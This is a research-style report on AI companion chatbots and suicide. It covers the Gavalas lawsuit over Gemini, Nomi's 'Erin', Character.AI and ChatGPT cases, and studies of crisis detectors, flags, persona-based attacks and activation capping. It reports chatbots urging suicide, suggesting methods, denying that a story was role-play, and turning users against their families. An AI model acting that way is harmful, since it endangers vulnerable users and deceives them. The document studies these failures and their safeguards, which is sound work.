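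Jargon's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (2026) is the most useful public account because her newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, reviewed transcripts as well as the complaint. Gavalas first talked about problems with his wife, and Gemini responded sympathetically. They then discussed whether AI could be sentient. In *The Assistant Axis*, both kinds of conversation moved the tested models away from the Assistant persona, but Gemini wasn't among them, so the match is only suggestive.

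Gemini's voice mode may have contributed. Gavalas often spoke to Gemini aloud through Gemini Live, which is built to respond to the emotion in a user's voice. His family says Gemini's tone changed when he began using it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the family alleges that Gemini started to speak as if it were influencing real-world events and took on a persona he had never requested.

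The other feature was Gemini's memory, which Google had decided that August to make automatic and persistent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, suggests that this decision may have played a part (quoted in Chow, 2026, *'Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real'*). Stored memories could have carried the relationship from one chat into the next, though the public excerpts don't show what Gemini had saved.

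Gemini was soon calling Gavalas its husband. In August he asked whether they were in a role-play so realistic that it made the player wonder if it was a game. His father alleges that Gemini told him they were not and treated this sensible question as a symptom, calling it a "classic dissociation response".

In September the story began to involve real places. Gemini wrote that it needed a robot body, that federal agents were watching Gavalas, and that he couldn't trust his father. On 29 September he drove more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami's airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying the robot. The complaint quotes instructions to destroy the vehicle and any witnesses. When no truck came, Gemini's messages attributed this to government surveillance and called the mission off. Two days later it sent him to collect a mannequin from the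 same facility, but the door code it had given him didn't work.

Either failure could have exposed the story as false, but Gemini worked each one into the plot. Jay Edelson, the father's lawyer, told Jargon that the real addresses made the missions more convincing, since an empty lot might have made Gavalas doubt the story.

Gemini then began to present his death as the only way left for them to be together. It called this "transference" and, in the excerpts quoted in the complaint, described dying as a choice to "arrive". Gavalas said several times that he was afraid and worried about his family. Gemini reassured him about the fear and suggested what he could leave behind to explain his absence. Presenting death as good and urging it are steps 4 and 5 on the scale, and the suggestions about his family come close to step 6. In their final conversation, Gemini also told him a couple of times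 to seek help and gave him a suicide hotline.

Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, it said that Gemini is designed not to suggest self-harm, that its models aren't perfect, and that Gemini had referred the man to a hotline "many times".

| Point in dispute | Joel Gavalas's allegation | Google's position | Transcripts, as Jargon describes them |
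|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the persona | Gemini adopted it without a request | The chats were a long fantasy role-play | Gavalas named the chatbot Xia |
| Whether Gemini admitted the fiction | It denied that this was role-play | It made clear that it was AI | It said several times that it was role-playing, then the story resumed |
| Response to danger | Google's systems flagged the account 38 times and nobody acted | Gemini gave a hotline many times | It gave a hotline in the final conversation, and at times tried to end the chat |

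Every column is consistent with a chatbot that sometimes admitted the fiction and at least once denied it. It is harder to tell where the persona came from. Gavalas chose the name, and IBTimes UK reports that he asked Gemini about an upgrade for "true AI companionship", so he was probably looking for some kind of relationship. But choosing a name doesn't amount to asking the chatbot to be his wife, let alone to invent federal agents. Google's description also assumes that he knew he was taking part in a fiction, though his question in August suggests that he wasn't sure.

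The 38 flags marked "sensitive" queries, a category that covered violence and illegal activity as well as self-harm, and the public reports don't give the number that concerned suicide. The Miami Herald reports allegations that the flags came within five weeks and that Google never restricted the account. Google has since redesigned Gemini's crisis help, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

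Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California in March 2026, and the company asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May. *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (MLex, 2026) reports Google's argument that his claims are framed as complaints about design but are really about what the chatbot wrote. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the related argument that a chatbot's changing output isn't a suitable target for product liability law.

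This resembles Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it, although her ruling doesn't bind a court in California. The distinction is hard to apply to a persona, which involves both. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google designed Gemini never to break character, which would be a design choice, but the evidence for it is what the character wrote.

Google also made an argument about the facts. According to Beck, a reporter for the news site Court Watch, the company said that Gemini once tried to end the conversation for Gavalas's safety, and he replied that it had misunderstood him. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck wrote. If Google wins on the legal argument, no jury will consider whether Gemini contributed to the death.

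### Al Nowatzki and a test without a person at risk

In January 2025, a chatbot character named Erin told Nowatzki, a podcaster in Minnesota, to kill himself. He had created Erin as a girlfriend on the companion app Nomi and had been talking with the character for about five months. He enjoyed pushing chatbots into absurd situations and had no intention of killing himself. He gave screenshots to MIT Technology Review, which published Eileen Guo's report on them that February.

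In the story, Erin had been killed, but Nowatzki kept talking to the character as though it could answer from an afterlife. When he said he wanted to be with Erin, the chatbot encouraged him and suggested methods of suicide. When he said his courage was failing and asked for more encouragement, the chatbot told him directly to do it. The conversation therefore went through steps 4 to 6 without the concealment that would make a reply hard to classify.

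Nowatzki had written the plot and asked leading questions, so the exchange doesn't show that a Nomi character would raise suicide unprompted. Glimpse AI, the company behind Nomi, told Guo that such a reply probably came from a deliberate attempt to get round the chatbot's intended behaviour. But Nowatzki tried a second Nomi companion, and it also suggested methods after only a few messages. He had switched on a feature that let the companion message him while he was away, and the next day he found two messages supporting the plan.

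The second companion's case is more worrying because it suggests that the danger may not lie mainly in long conversations. Erin could have developed a strong tendency to agree over five months, but the newer character had no such history. A chatbot with weak safeguards may encourage suicide after very little drift.

A company representative first told Nowatzki that Nomi took suicide seriously but didn't want to "censor" its AI's language and thoughts. Glimpse AI later argued that blocking sensitive words would cut off users who needed someone to listen. That concern is reasonable, and therapists in the study by Judd and colleagues criticised a chatbot for closing down conversations about suicide. But it doesn't explain why the companion told a user to die rather than just listening to him.

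This record is better evidence about the chatbot than either lawsuit because the user was alive to explain what he had meant, and he supplied the messages himself when no claim for damages depended on them. It does not show how someone in real danger would have responded, and no court appears to have examined it.

### Death as a way to reach the character

In all three stories, death came to mean being with the character. This was false because the characters existed only as replies to messages, and nobody was waiting for the user. But the idea follows easily from a romance between a person with a body and a character without one. The plot can bring the character into the user's world, as Gemini's missions were meant to do, or take the user to the character, which in these stories meant dying. It can also let the couple remain apart, which is the only true version but makes an unsatisfying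 love story.

A model continuing the story could arrive at the third option without any aim of harming the user, because lovers reunited after death are common in the fiction it learned from. This explanation fits what is known about how personas work, but nobody appears to have tested it, for example by comparing a romantic character with a friend in otherwise identical conversations. The similarity among the four cases (these and the Belgian one below) could also come from selection, since journalists and lawyers may more readily notice a death that resembles a tragic romance than one that followed months of dull, discouraging replies.

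The cases differ in who proposed the reunion. Setzer suggested dying together, at least in the published exchange, and Nowatzki said he wanted to join Erin. Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini introduced the idea to his son. A safety test that only checks whether a chatbot raises suicide on its own would catch the behavior alleged of Gemini but miss the other two cases, where the failure was in how the character answered.

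People who are thinking about suicide are often ambivalent, and counsellors try to strengthen whatever is holding them back. Gavalas named two such things, his fear and his family. Because Gemini's story presented death as a passage, it treated his fear as something the couple would face together and his family's grief as something that could be dealt with by explaining, rather than treating either as a reason to live. The transcript evidence for this is unusually direct, because he raised the objections more than once and Gemini answered them.

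### Cases with thinner evidence, and one without a character

Other cases are less well documented or fit the pattern less closely. The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the earliest of them in 2023. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and filed an unredacted version of the complaint in October. In that version, he alleges that the company's chatbots sometimes advised users to harm or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). A newer suit against Google concerns a 13-year-old girl (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Should Terrify All of Us'*).

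| Case | Persona | What the family or state alleges | Main weakness of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2023 | Eliza, a companion on the app Chai | A man with severe anxiety about climate change died after six weeks of conversation, and his widow blamed the chatbot | It rests on the widow's account and a few published messages |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, 2026 | Several characters | Characters encouraged self-harm, and one told a user to die | Nobody has explained how the quoted chats came about |
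| Suit against Google, reported November 2026 | None mentioned | Gemini helped a girl plan suicide | It is a recent allegation |

The Belgian case is the closest to Gavalas's. Eliza told the man that they would live together in paradise, and he offered to sacrifice himself if it would save the planet. Chai's developers responded by adding a crisis message.

Kentucky's examples look quite different. The replies quoted in NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* are mostly insults, and in one case a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive. These characters may have been hostile from the start, as they don't appear to have moved gradually from comfort to encouragement.

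Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour but couldn't. This is weak evidence against the state's account, because Character.AI had added safety measures since the 2025 chats, and a reporter's test is unlikely to recreate whatever came before those chats.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that it encouraged him to confide in it instead of his family, validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his suicide. All three alleged behaviors are on the six-step scale, although ChatGPT was not playing a fictional character.

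OpenAI denied liability and argued that he had misused the chatbot. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. As in Gavalas's case, repeated referrals don't rule out the alleged encouragement.

The comparison suggests that a chatbot can isolate a user or help with a suicide plan without role-play. The role-play cases also involve a reason to die that exists only in the story, whereas Raine's parents don't allege that ChatGPT promised to meet him after his death. But one case can't establish a general difference, and a chatbot that tells a user it understands him better than his family does is already acting partly as a companion.

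### How far the records can establish cause

Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but even a shocking reply isn't enough to show that the user would otherwise have lived. A civil court can reach a conclusion with less certainty than a scientist would want, because a plaintiff generally has to show only that an allegation is more likely true than not. Neither the Setzer settlement nor the Gavalas suit has produced a finding even by that standard.

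The published excerpts are a small and unrepresentative part of the conversations. Joel Gavalas's complaint is 42 pages long. Even if it were all quotations, with as much text per page as the printed logs, it would reproduce only about 2% of them. His lawyers chose the worst passages, which may be genuine and still mislead readers about how often Gemini wrote such things or what came just before.

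Companies choose their evidence too. Google said that Gemini gave a hotline many times, but did not say how it behaved between referrals. OpenAI complained that Raine's parents had quoted selectively, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. Leaving out context can change how a reply reads. The disputed reply to Setzer reads as encouragement without its next sentence, but may be the opposite when read in full.

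Users may have written some of the lines that a log attributes to the chatbot. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and the company said in October 2024 that Setzer had done this in a number of sexually explicit exchanges. It didn't make that claim about the messages on suicide. Still, a reader can't tell who wrote a line from a transcript that shows only the final text, and an edited line could have influenced every later reply.

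Each person's life outside the chat also matters. Setzer had received a diagnosis a few months before he died. Gavalas had no documented mental-health problems, but Chow reports that he was going through a difficult divorce and that police had arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence against his wife. He pleaded not guilty. In September a traffic offence put him in breach of an agreement that would have ended the case, and he was due in court in October. A complete account of his last weeks has to include the divorce and the charge as well as Gemini.

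Prior trouble doesn't clear the chatbot, because a harmful reply may matter most to someone who is already close to suicide. Epidemiologists express the possible contribution as a fraction:

share of deaths due to exposure = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

R₁ is the risk of suicide among people exposed to such replies, and R₀ is the risk the same people would have had without them. If R₀ is 2 in 1,000 and R₁ is 3 in 1,000, one third of the deaths in the exposed group are due to the replies, but there is no way to tell from these figures alone which deaths those are. Judging only by the figures, the replies more likely than not caused a particular death only if they more than doubled the risk. Details of the individual case, such as a user dropping a plan after one reply and returning to it after another, could shift that judgment either way.

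Nobody knows R₁ or R₀ for emotional role-play, and we can't work them out from the number of lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times reports that Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users. If their annual suicide rate were 10 in 100,000, an illustrative figure, about 2,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. A few of those deaths would very likely follow intense conversations with a character, and some families would reasonably suspect a connection.

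The count could just as easily be too low. Joel Gavalas found his son's logs only because he searched the computer about two weeks after the death. Other families may never look, may not have the password, or may prefer not to sue. Conversations that helped someone stay alive don't lead to wrongful-death suits, so court records can't show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. To find out, researchers would need to follow chatbot users and similar people who don't use chatbots over time and compare the two groups.

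Complete logs would answer a narrower set of questions, which are the ones on which the families and companies disagree most:

- who introduced the romance, and who first connected it with death
- how often the chatbot discouraged suicide or gave a hotline, and what it wrote in the next few messages
- whether the user edited or regenerated any replies
- which system prompt, stored memories and model version were behind each reply
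- what triggered each internal flag, and whether anyone read it

The fourth item requires the hidden instructions and memories as well as the messages a user can see. Without them, investigators can't tell whether a company set the persona, the user requested it or the model drifted into it, and they can't replay the conversation accurately. With the full context, they could run the same model again from the point where the persona appeared, with and without the persona, and see whether its replies changed. This would be good evidence about what caused the replies, but the experiment can't include the person who received them.

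The companies hold most of the chat transcripts, and one of these companies, Character.AI, is for sale. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose transcripts in connection with a sale, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general have asked for protections because the records include children's and adults' private conversations about their mental health. These conversations could help researchers estimate how often characters encourage suicide, but the users never agreed to be studied.

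## Why crisis safeguards miss risk inside a story

Joel Gavalas says there were 38 flags on his son's account, and Google says Gemini gave his son hotline referrals. If both are right, two crisis safeguards meant to act when a user seems at risk worked as designed, but the story continued.

Several safeguards can respond to a risky message. The model itself may detect the danger, a separate detector may flag the message, the app may show a hotline number, and a person may review the flag. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), which tested four consumer chatbots, counts the model's safety training as only one of three layers of protection.

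Suppose a user has spent 200 turns role-playing a sea voyage with a chatbot that plays a devoted ship's captain. At turn 30, the user mentioned outside the story that they had been thinking about suicide. Now they write, "This will be my last voyage." The message could mean that the user's character is retiring, that the user is tired of the app, or that the user intends to die.

### Fiction and intent in the same words

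The obvious continuation for the model is a farewell scene. To stop the story and ask about suicide, it would have to connect this line with a message from 170 turns earlier, which may no longer be in the context, and give that connection more weight than the plot.

Models have become much better at responding when the danger is plain. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published what it calls the most expansive independent evaluation so far in August 2026. It had three main steps:

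1. The researchers created 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real chats to make these users more realistic.
2. The simulated users talked with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each.
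3. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which the researchers had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users connect with other people. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

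Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested the user was writing about their own suicide, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* also describes models helping with role-play about the user's own death.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* that a friend had shown her suicide fiction Claude had been writing, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. A real person's name in the plot should lead a model to check whether the story is about the user. Such a name stands out much less in a role-play, where the user appears in every scene.

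### When writing about suicide is legitimate

Refusing every story about suicide would also be a failure. Novelists and playwrights write about suicide, and so do people who have survived an attempt or lost someone to it. A user may find it easier to give their despair to a character than to state it directly. If the chatbot refuses, it may take away the only way the user was ready to talk about it.

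Conversations about suicide can also help outside fiction. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) points out that many people with suicidal thoughts never seek professional help, and that some users say ChatGPT saved their lives. Nobody can check these personal reports against what would have happened without the chatbot. The same is true of a family's belief that a chatbot contributed to a death, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other.

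An earlier study shows that a chatbot can be too cautious and too permissive at once. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that 13 clinicians rated the risk of answering each of 30 questions. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time but tended to avoid therapeutic ones, including a low-risk question about where to find help online. The models are now old and the researchers asked each question on its own, but the result shows why how often a chatbot refuses is a poor measure of its safety.

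The dispute over fiction is therefore about what should make a chatbot stop. Transluce calls suicide-related creative writing a "gray area" behaviour. Half of its 14 behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, while the other half, evidently including this one, are more exploratory. The results show that models often help with such writing despite signs of personal risk, but not how often that help does harm.

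A farewell note is different because the user could use it in a real suicide, even if it was written for a story. For most other writing, it seems reasonable for the chatbot to pause and ask when the plot starts to match the user's life, since a novelist can answer in a few seconds. The chatbot should ask at weaker signs of a match in role-play than in a short story, because the character speaks directly to the user, who can mistake its approval for advice.

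### Subtle cues and slow changes

Models respond less well when a user only hints at the risk, even outside fiction. Mpathic, which consults for the leading AI labs, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* calls these conversations role-plays, meaning that someone acts as a patient, as in a therapist's training, rather than that the user and chatbot share a fiction.

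The six models in the test handled explicit risk fairly well, but almost all struggled with subtler signals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score across safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Mpathic's co-founder, Danielle Schlosser, told Axios that advice tends to get worse in long conversations. The company has a commercial interest in finding problems it can help fix, but GeekWire reports that trained clinicians scored every reply, so the results depend less on an automated judge that could miss problems.

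A slow change can also be hard to catch. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an auditing system built to find exchanges in which user and chatbot gradually intensify each other. SIM-VAIL scores each turn separately.

SIM-VAIL's simulated users each combine one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, with one of six intentions, such as seeking closeness or getting approval for a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of at most ten turns. A language model scored the chatbots' replies on 13 clinical dimensions, including how the chatbots responded to self-harm and whether they encouraged dependence or glamorised symptoms.

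Concerning behaviour increased over the conversations, steeply with users who had mania or psychosis and more gradually with those who had depression or insecure attachment. A safeguard that looks for a sudden change would therefore be least useful for the second group, who seem closest to the users in the romantic cases. Scores for concerning behaviour were highest when users wanted to rely on the chatbot emotionally or wanted it to affirm an extreme state as meaningful. Among users with depression, romanticising distress in this way was especially likely to draw a concerning reply. A tragic love story can invite such romanticising even if the user doesn't ask for it.

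The upward trend doesn't by itself show that length causes harm, because the simulated users were probing for failures and could have become more provocative with each turn. Their conversations also ended early if the model playing the user flagged a violation. The ranking of chatbots is useful but becoming outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest, and newer models generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

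Scores from two judge models correlated at 0.9, but both models could be making the same mistake. The *Nature Medicine* version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), includes a validation study with clinicians.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found trade-offs between kinds of risk, so a change that reduces one may increase another. For example, a chatbot made colder to discourage dependence might respond worse to distress. They inferred the trade-offs from how scores varied together and did not test them by modifying a chatbot.

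### What a detector can tell from one message

Some companies run a separate detector alongside the chatbot. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise signs of crisis and show support in real time. A separate detector has the advantage of not having to stay in character, but it still has to interpret the user's words.

How much of the conversation it reads makes a large difference. Suppose the odds that a user is thinking about suicide are 1 to 1,000 before any cue appears, and that each ambiguous cue is three times as likely to come from a user at risk as from anyone else. After n independent cues:

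odds = (1 / 1,000) × 3ⁿ

One cue raises the probability to 0.3%, which is far too low to justify interrupting anyone, but six cues raise it to 42%. A detector that reads one message at a time would assess each cue at 0.3% and never act.

In a story, however, the cues are not independent. A single decision to write about a dying sailor will produce a storm, a farewell and a last voyage. Adding these cues up as if they were separate evidence would greatly exaggerate the risk. Detecting a person in danger requires the conversation history, but in dark fiction that history is full of false signs of danger.

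These false signs make it hard to choose how sensitive a safeguard should be. In a made-up example, an app handles a million messages a day in dark stories, and 1,000 of them come from users who are thinking about suicide.

| Detector setting | Risky messages flagged | Risky messages missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90% and wrongly flags 2% of the rest | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4% |
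| Strict: catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 500 | 500 | 999 | 33% |

The sensitive setting would interrupt thousands of people who are only writing fiction. The strict setting flags fewer messages, so the company gets far fewer complaints but misses half of the risky messages.

A detector that waits for an explicit plan may also act late. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) bases its suicide scenarios on a three-step theory. First, pain and hopelessness create a desire to die. The desire grows when the pain exceeds the person's sense of connection, and an attempt becomes possible once the person has the capability. On this theory, a character that turns a user against their family could increase the danger well before anyone mentions a plan.

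The researchers started with 18 reported cases of harm, three each for suicide, depression, psychosis, anorexia, addiction and homicide. They used GPT-5 to write variations on each case for 24 demographic groups, producing 2,160 scenarios. Four models then had 8,640 conversations, averaging about 18 turns, with simulated users whose condition worsened in stages. GPT-5-mini classified 37% of the models' replies as making harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as making little difference.

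The judge received a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues withheld the conversation so that the judge would assess each turn independently, but this gives it much the same limitation as a detector that reads single messages. A promise to wait for the user could be kind or dangerous depending on what the user had just proposed. Without that context, the judge probably rated some replies as more harmful than they were and others as less harmful.

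The 37% figure is also not specific to suicide. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was one of the models tested, and a smaller model from the same family judged the replies, so their shared tendencies could have affected the result. The study is more useful for finding situations where models fail, since some models made matters worse in over 70% of their replies in certain high-risk scenarios.

### A hotline number, then back to the story

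Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports a similar finding from DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI, in which the models correctly identified distress but gave no referral in 35% of conversations, often offering empathetic words instead.

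A product change meant to protect users can make referrals less common. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode for users under 18. Common Sense Media wrote 390 mental-health prompts to test it, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the new mode gave a hotline number for 23% of those 201 prompts, down from 33% before the launch, and mentioned a specific medical or mental-health professional for 58%, down from 68%.

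Even when a reply includes a hotline number, it may also contain harmful text. Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occurred in the same reply, according to Axios. For example, a reply might include advice to seek support, followed by the scene the user had asked for. This is some improvement, because older models were more likely to write the scene without any warning. But a test that checks only for a hotline number would pass a model that gives the number and still writes the scene. Mpathic's clinicians avoided this problem by rating helpful and harmful behaviour separately within each reply.

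In role-play, the warning and the story may also come from different parts of the product. The app can show a banner with a crisis number while the captain, in the same reply, welcomes the user aboard for the last voyage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to compare their apps with their APIs. Apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps than through the APIs. A banner may still help someone who is ready to call, but it doesn't change what the character writes.

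A chatbot's replies after a warning matter as much as the warning itself. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* gave 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days, in which a simulated user moved from odd experiences toward psychosis. It concludes that evaluators should consider when a model recognises the problem, how stable that recognition is, and whether the intervention is appropriate. By this standard, a chatbot playing a captain fails on stability if it gives a hotline number at turn 200 and resumes the voyage at turn 201, even if the message at turn 200 was perfect.

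### A flag that reaches nobody

An internal flag helps only if it leads to action, such as giving the user a different reply or having a trained person read the conversation and contact someone. Both depend on arrangements outside the model, which may be missing or too slow.

Alerts to parents are one such arrangement. OpenAI says that its employees review all flagged content before it notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. In a test, Common Sense Media linked a dozen teen accounts to parental accounts and spent up to an hour messaging about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the parental accounts received an alert.

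KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI has serious concerns about the test's method. The company says that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may have delayed them further. If so, the test is weak evidence of how alerts work on accounts that have been linked for weeks. But a parent who links an account because they are worried that evening would face the same delay.

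Role-play makes human review slower. At the sensitive setting in the invented example, the detector produces 20,880 flags a day, and reviewing each one for five minutes would take 1,740 hours. Five minutes may not be enough to tell a dark plot from a real intention. At 150 words a turn, the captain's voyage is 30,000 words long, or about two hours' reading, and the clearest warning is near the beginning. A reviewer who sees only the last few messages would miss that warning and have the same trouble as the detector.

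Sometimes nothing connects the chat to people who could help. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a woman who died at 29 and had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case shows that having a therapist and close friends doesn't ensure that any of them will hear what a user tells a chatbot.

### Few tests include a companion persona

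Most of these results concern general assistants, so they are limited evidence about emotional role-play. The table compares the four large tests with two earlier ones that gave chatbots a character to play.

| Test | Who the chatbot spoke as | User's state | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Assistants, sometimes with requests for role-play | Suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania | About 20 messages on average |
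| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Assistants | Five psychiatric vulnerabilities | Up to 10 turns |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Four language models, not companion apps | Six worsening conditions | About 18 turns on average |
| Mpathic | Six major models | Explicit or subtle suicide risk | 10 to 15 turns |
| Liao, Lim and colleagues | Companion characters, as well as assistants | Thinking about or planning suicide | 20 turns |
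| *Persistent Personas?* | Fictional characters | Calm | More than 100 rounds |

The study by Liao, Lim and colleagues comes closest to combining an assigned companion persona with suicidal distress over many turns, but it lasts 20 turns, a tenth of the captain's voyage. Nicholls and colleagues' transcript with Lee and the 589 real histories that Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed involve distress over much longer conversations, but their personas mostly arose during the conversation, and no company had assigned them. No published test appears to follow an assigned companion persona through hundreds of emotional turns with a suicidal user.

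Another comparison suggests that results for assistants may overstate how safe companion apps are. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in which simulated teenagers in crisis talked with general models and with companions such as Character.AI and JanitorAI. The general models gave no suitable referral in about 25% of conversations. The companions did worse on all five measures, including referral and recognising when a human professional should take over. As in the study by Liao, Lim and colleagues, the products differed in more than their personas, so personas alone may not explain the gap.

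Longer tests are becoming easier to run. *SimAI* (2026) used 42 simulated users to hold long conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It applied the Lee study's scoring framework without needing a psychologist to play every user. The same method could test whether a warning given at turn 30 still affects a companion character's replies at turn 200.

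## What reduces the risk, and at what cost

Developers can limit how far a model moves from its Assistant persona, train it to respond better, or build limits into the app, and lawmakers can require some of these measures. Each has drawbacks for users, including some who were never in danger. The first measure has the most direct evidence, because researchers have replayed the same harmful conversations with and without it.

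### Activation capping

The researchers behind *The Assistant Axis* developed a method called activation capping, which acts while the model is writing. It checks how far the model's activations extend along the axis that separates the default Assistant from role-played characters. If they fall below a set minimum, it raises them to that minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

- h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and the arrow means that the result replaces it.
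- v is the Assistant Axis, scaled here to a length of one.
- ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on the axis.
- τ is the minimum projection allowed.
- min(…, 0) is the smaller of the two values, so it is zero whenever the projection is already above τ.

In the earlier two-number example, the axis direction was (0.8, 0.6) and the reply as an angel had activations (3, 2), which gave a projection of 3.6. If τ is 5, the projection is 1.4 too low, so the formula adds 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.12, 0.84) to the activations.

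| Invented example | Activations before | Projection before | Activations after | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average default Assistant | (5, 4) | 6.4 | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Reply as an angel | (3, 2) | 3.6 | (4.12, 2.84) | 5 |
| Reply as a demon | (0, 6) | 3.6 | (1.12, 6.84) | 5 |

Capping brings both the angel and the demon closer to the Assistant, but they differ from each other exactly as much as before. It doesn't remove whatever else makes the demon more harmful.

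To set the minimum, the researchers looked at the projections of 912,000 sample replies. Of the four levels they tried, the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. This was close to the default Assistant's average, so capping must slightly alter some ordinary replies. Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. Capping a single layer wasn't enough to be useful, and the best settings covered eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

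With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without capping, the attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. The models did no worse overall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

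The researchers chose the settings partly based on results from these same tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks. None of the four benchmarks measured how well a capped model plays a character or writes fiction, which is the ability most likely to suffer in a companion app.

The replayed conversations are more relevant to suicide. Capping produced Llama's safer replies to the user who wanted to leave the world behind. The capped Qwen still comforted the user who was afraid to disclose a trauma, but it suggested connecting with other people instead of promising to be their only companion. In the insider-trading role-play, the capped Qwen still accepted the broker role, then refused the unethical requests or offered ethical alternatives. A model may therefore be able to keep a role without keeping all of the character's values, as a safe companion would need to.

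The replays used the original user messages, so the simulated user never responded to the better replies. A real user might have called a friend or accused the chatbot of turning cold. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to treat someone at risk, and they leave open how to use the method in a product. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't alter its activations, so the model's developer would have to provide capping.

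They also suggest measuring the projection during real conversations, which would detect drift without altering the model. For a general assistant, a falling projection could trigger a closer look at the chat. A companion that plays a ship's captain would start far from the Assistant, so its alarm would need to be set relative to the captain's usual position. Even then, the alarm would miss a captain who was dangerous from the first message.

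### Rules and training for leaving a role

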